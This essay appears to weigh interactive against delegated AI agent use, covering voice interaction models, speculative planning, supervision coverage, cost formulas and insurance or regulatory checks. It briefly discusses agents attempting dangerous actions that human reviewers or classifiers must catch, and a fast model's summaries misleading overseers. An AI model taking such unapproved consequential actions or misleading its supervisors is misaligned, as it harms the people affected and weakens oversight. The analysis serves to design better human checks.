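The model works in 200-millisecond slices. In each one, it processes the latest 200 milliseconds of input and then generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. The next slice of input arrives while the user hears that output. Suppose a user starts to object while the system is speaking. An ordinary voice assistant relies on separate software to guess whether the user has interrupted. The interaction model receives the first sounds of the objection in its next slice and can itself determine whether to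 stop.

This leaves no time for long reasoning, so a second model does that in the background. A request for a new report would go like this:

1. The interaction model hears the request and sends the whole conversation to the background model.
2. The background model reasons, searches and uses tools, while the interaction model keeps talking to the user and answers any questions.
3. As results come back, the interaction model works them into the conversation at a suitable moment.

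Thinking Machines compared its model, TML-Interaction-Small, with OpenAI's voice model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings:

| | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal | GPT-realtime-2.0, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before responding | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s |
| Handling interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 |
| Spoken tasks with several rounds | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
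| Following written instructions | 89.7% | 89.6% | 95.2% |

The new model responds fastest and handles interruptions far better, but OpenAI's model is more capable when it has time to reason. Google's fastest voice model, with a delay of 0.57 seconds, comes much closer to the new model's speed.

The 0.40 seconds is also only the time until the model starts to respond. On a set of spoken reasoning questions, the model got 75.7% right alone and 96.5% with the slower background model, which removed about six-sevenths of the errors. Someone who asks a hard question may hear a reply in under half a second but has to wait longer for a more reliable answer.

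Size is a serious limit. The model has 276 billion weights, of which it uses 12 billion at a time, and Thinking Machines says its larger models are too slow to serve this way. If an interaction model took 250 milliseconds to process each 200-millisecond slice, it would fall steadily further behind the conversation. After a minute, it would be responding to what the user said 12 seconds earlier. Faster hardware would therefore make it possible for more capable models to hold this kind of conversation, whereas for an ordinary chatbot it would only shorten the wait.

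SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that only selected partners had access at launch. Thinking Machines planned to release larger models later in the year. The benchmarks measure how well the model converses, not whether people get more work done with it.

For programmers, the most interesting use may be one in which they still write the code and the AI checks it. Thinking Machines gives the example of asking the model to speak up when the user has written a bug. This should protect programmers' skills better than watching an agent write, and they don't have to try to read as fast as a model can write.

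### Planning with an agent

A person can guide an agent's work without being present for all of it. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype for web tasks, first drafts a plan as a list of steps. The user can edit the plan, and the agent starts work only after the user accepts it. After that, the user can pause the agent or take over its browser, and the agent asks for approval before actions that may be hard to undo.

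This puts the person's effort where it takes the least time. If reading a plan takes one minute and a bad plan wastes ten minutes of human time later, checking saves time when more than one plan in ten is bad. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that bad plans are often at least that common, though some of the rejected plans might have worked.

Joint planning needs a fast model only while the person is there. The user could draft the plan with a fast version, then let a cheaper, slower one carry it out. OpenAI's guide describes a related option in GPT-6, where a program can raise or lower the model's reasoning effort during a conversation without losing the cached history. A user could get quick replies to simple questions and more thorough work on the hard parts.

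Speculative planning makes a slow agent seem faster, much as speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A small, quick agent drafts the next steps of a plan, and a larger one works out what it would have done at each step. If the two disagree, the system discards the draft from that point on. The user sees the drafts as they appear and can interrupt with a correction.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each step takes the quick agent two seconds to draft and the slow agent 20 seconds to check. The slow agent would need 200 seconds alone. But several copies of it can work on different steps at the same time. One copy starts work on the tenth step after 18 seconds, when the first nine drafts are ready, so if every draft is right, the plan is complete after 38 seconds.

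If the fifth draft is wrong, the slow agent corrects it after 28 seconds. The quick agent then redrafts the rest, and the plan is ready after 56 seconds. The system discards five checks that it based on the mistake, so it uses the slow agent 15 times instead of ten. Because the system uses extra tokens to shorten the wait, falling token prices help a person who waits for the plan, even though they are usually an argument for long unattended runs.

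The user may read too slowly to interrupt in time, however. If each step is 30 tokens long, an adult reading at about 5.3 tokens per second finishes the fifth draft after roughly 30 seconds, two seconds after the slow agent has corrected it. The user can still catch mistakes that both agents make, such as misunderstanding the request. For other mistakes, being able to interrupt helps mainly when the larger model is slow.

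Cognition avoids the reading problem by giving its fast model, SWE-grep, the narrower job of finding code for a slower agent. Pan and colleagues had SWE-grep return a list of files and line numbers instead of a summary, because a fast model might draw the wrong conclusion and mislead the more capable one. On a selection of difficult coding tasks, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved as many problems with SWE-grep as without it, and took much less time. The user gets an answer sooner but has no new decision to make.

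### Does a blend keep the human checks?

OpenAI forecasts that interactive and delegated use will blend, and they already do in parts of its own products. With GPT-6, a user can send a correction while the model is working, and the model continues without losing what it has finished. The model can also keep reasoning or answer part of a request while it waits for a tool. If the checkout tests take ten minutes, the programmer can spend that time discussing gift vouchers with the model.

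These features make an agent easier to steer, but they don't ensure that anyone checks it. Correcting the agent can change what it does next, but won't bring back an email it has already sent.

Suppose a programmer talks to a fast model for 20 minutes while five agents work in the background. Each agent takes an action every ten seconds, so together they take 600. The fast model mentions one action every 30 seconds, and the programmer carefully considers each one it mentions. The programmer is present the whole time but looks at only 40 actions, about 7% of the total. This would count as close supervision in a study that measured how long people stayed active.

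The programmer also depends on the fast model to choose what to mention. Cognition does not use summaries because a weaker model's summary can mislead another model, and it can mislead a person too. A fluent voice that answers in 0.40 seconds might make the work seem better supervised than it is, although nobody seems to have tested this.

The important question is whether a consequential action waits for the user's decision. Magentic-UI waits for the user to approve plans and actions that are hard to undo. An interaction model could do the same if its harness blocked the background agent until the user agreed, but the design doesn't require this.

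OpenAI's guide shows how easily a developer can move the checks. It suggests instructing the model to finish all the work it is allowed to do before asking for approval, so that approval is the last step before it publishes a site or deploys a change. It also suggests instructing the model not to add approval steps because of "hypothetical risk". Leaving approval until last is efficient and still protects the final action, but it replaces several small checks with one large review, which makes it delegated use with a stop at the end.

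A blend can therefore keep the most important checks while dropping many others. Losing the smaller checks may do little harm for a reversible edit to a test copy of a shop. But the person has to be able to stop a payment or a database deletion before it happens, and being in the conversation at the time isn't enough.

### When interactive use costs less

If the person would do something else during a delegated run, and tokens cost almost nothing, interactive use is cheaper when

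steps × (review + wait) < (briefing + final review) / success rate

A faster model shortens only the wait for its responses. If the reviews alone take longer than delegation, interactive use will be slower even with a model that responds instantly.

The last row of the earlier cost model is a good place to test this. There, the job has 20 steps that take 30 seconds each to review, and delegation takes ten minutes of human time and succeeds 95% of the time. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the longest wait per step at which interactive use still costs no more than delegation, tokens included:

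| Assumption | Longest wait per step |
|---|---|
| As in the cost model | 2 seconds |
| Each step takes 35 seconds to review | None is short enough |
| Each step takes 20 seconds to review | 12 seconds |
| Delegation succeeds 70% of the time | 14 seconds |
| The programmer has nothing else to do during a ten-minute run | 34 seconds |

Saving a second of review through a better interface shortens a task as much as getting the model's response a second sooner. A clear display of what changed could therefore save as much time as a faster chip, and it would still help once waits were close to zero, when more speed could not make up for slow review.

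Interactive use also doesn't have much of an advantage unless delegation is fairly unreliable or the person's time is hard to use elsewhere. Delegation is often unreliable when requirements are vague, because the agent can't ask about something nobody has thought of yet. An engineer's time is hard to use elsewhere during an outage, because they have nothing more important to do.

It is harder to predict which approach is better for long jobs. Agents fail more often on them, which favours interactive use, but interactive use also makes a person sit through more waits and reviews. As models improve, agents succeed more often on any given job, so interactive use can stay competitive on that job only if waits keep getting shorter or people find quicker ways to review. Interactive use might still be the better choice for the new, harder jobs that people start to give to agents.

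### What buyers, insurers and regulators could change

Companies train models to do well on the tests that customers look at, and most of these tests reward an agent for finishing a task without help. Baronio and colleagues want more attention paid to qualities these tests miss, such as how well a model infers what the user wants and how easy its work is to follow. Large buyers could compare models by having their own staff use them and measuring how much staff time it takes to reach a result they accept. Sellers would then have a reason to train models that work well with people. Output speed would be a poor substitute for this measure, since SWE-1.6 became more tiresome to use even though its tokens per second stayed the same.

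Insurers could affect the choice between interactive tools and autonomous agents by charging for the risk that remains with each. A firm that bears only part of the damage from its mistakes can save money by skipping checks that are worth their cost overall. If its premium reflected all the damage, it would have a reason to keep those checks.

An insurer would need to know whether the supervision works. It could plant dangerous actions among real ones, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers did, and count how many the firm stops. Suppose an agent attempts one dangerous action in every 1,000 jobs, and each one that isn't stopped costs $50,000. Without checks, the expected loss is $50 per job. People who catch 13.6% of these actions, as the testers did, reduce it to $43.20, and a classifier that blocks 89% reduces it to $5.50. On those figures, the insurer would charge less for unattended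 work with the classifier than for work with a person approving actions.

That would count against the weakest form of interactive use, but not against every kind of human check. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it can't detect that the shop's owner meant vouchers to count as discounts. An insurer might reasonably charge lower premiums to firms whose staff settle such questions before the work starts and test the result afterwards.

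Unlike a single firm, regulators can impose the burden of a check on all competitors at once. A useful rule would list a few kinds of action, such as large payments or changes to medical records, and require someone to see the likely effects of each action and agree to it before it goes ahead. The list would have to be short, because people who approve hundreds of actions stop reading them. A general rule that a person must be "in the loop" would be less useful, because a firm could easily satisfy it by having a programmer chat to a model while it works.
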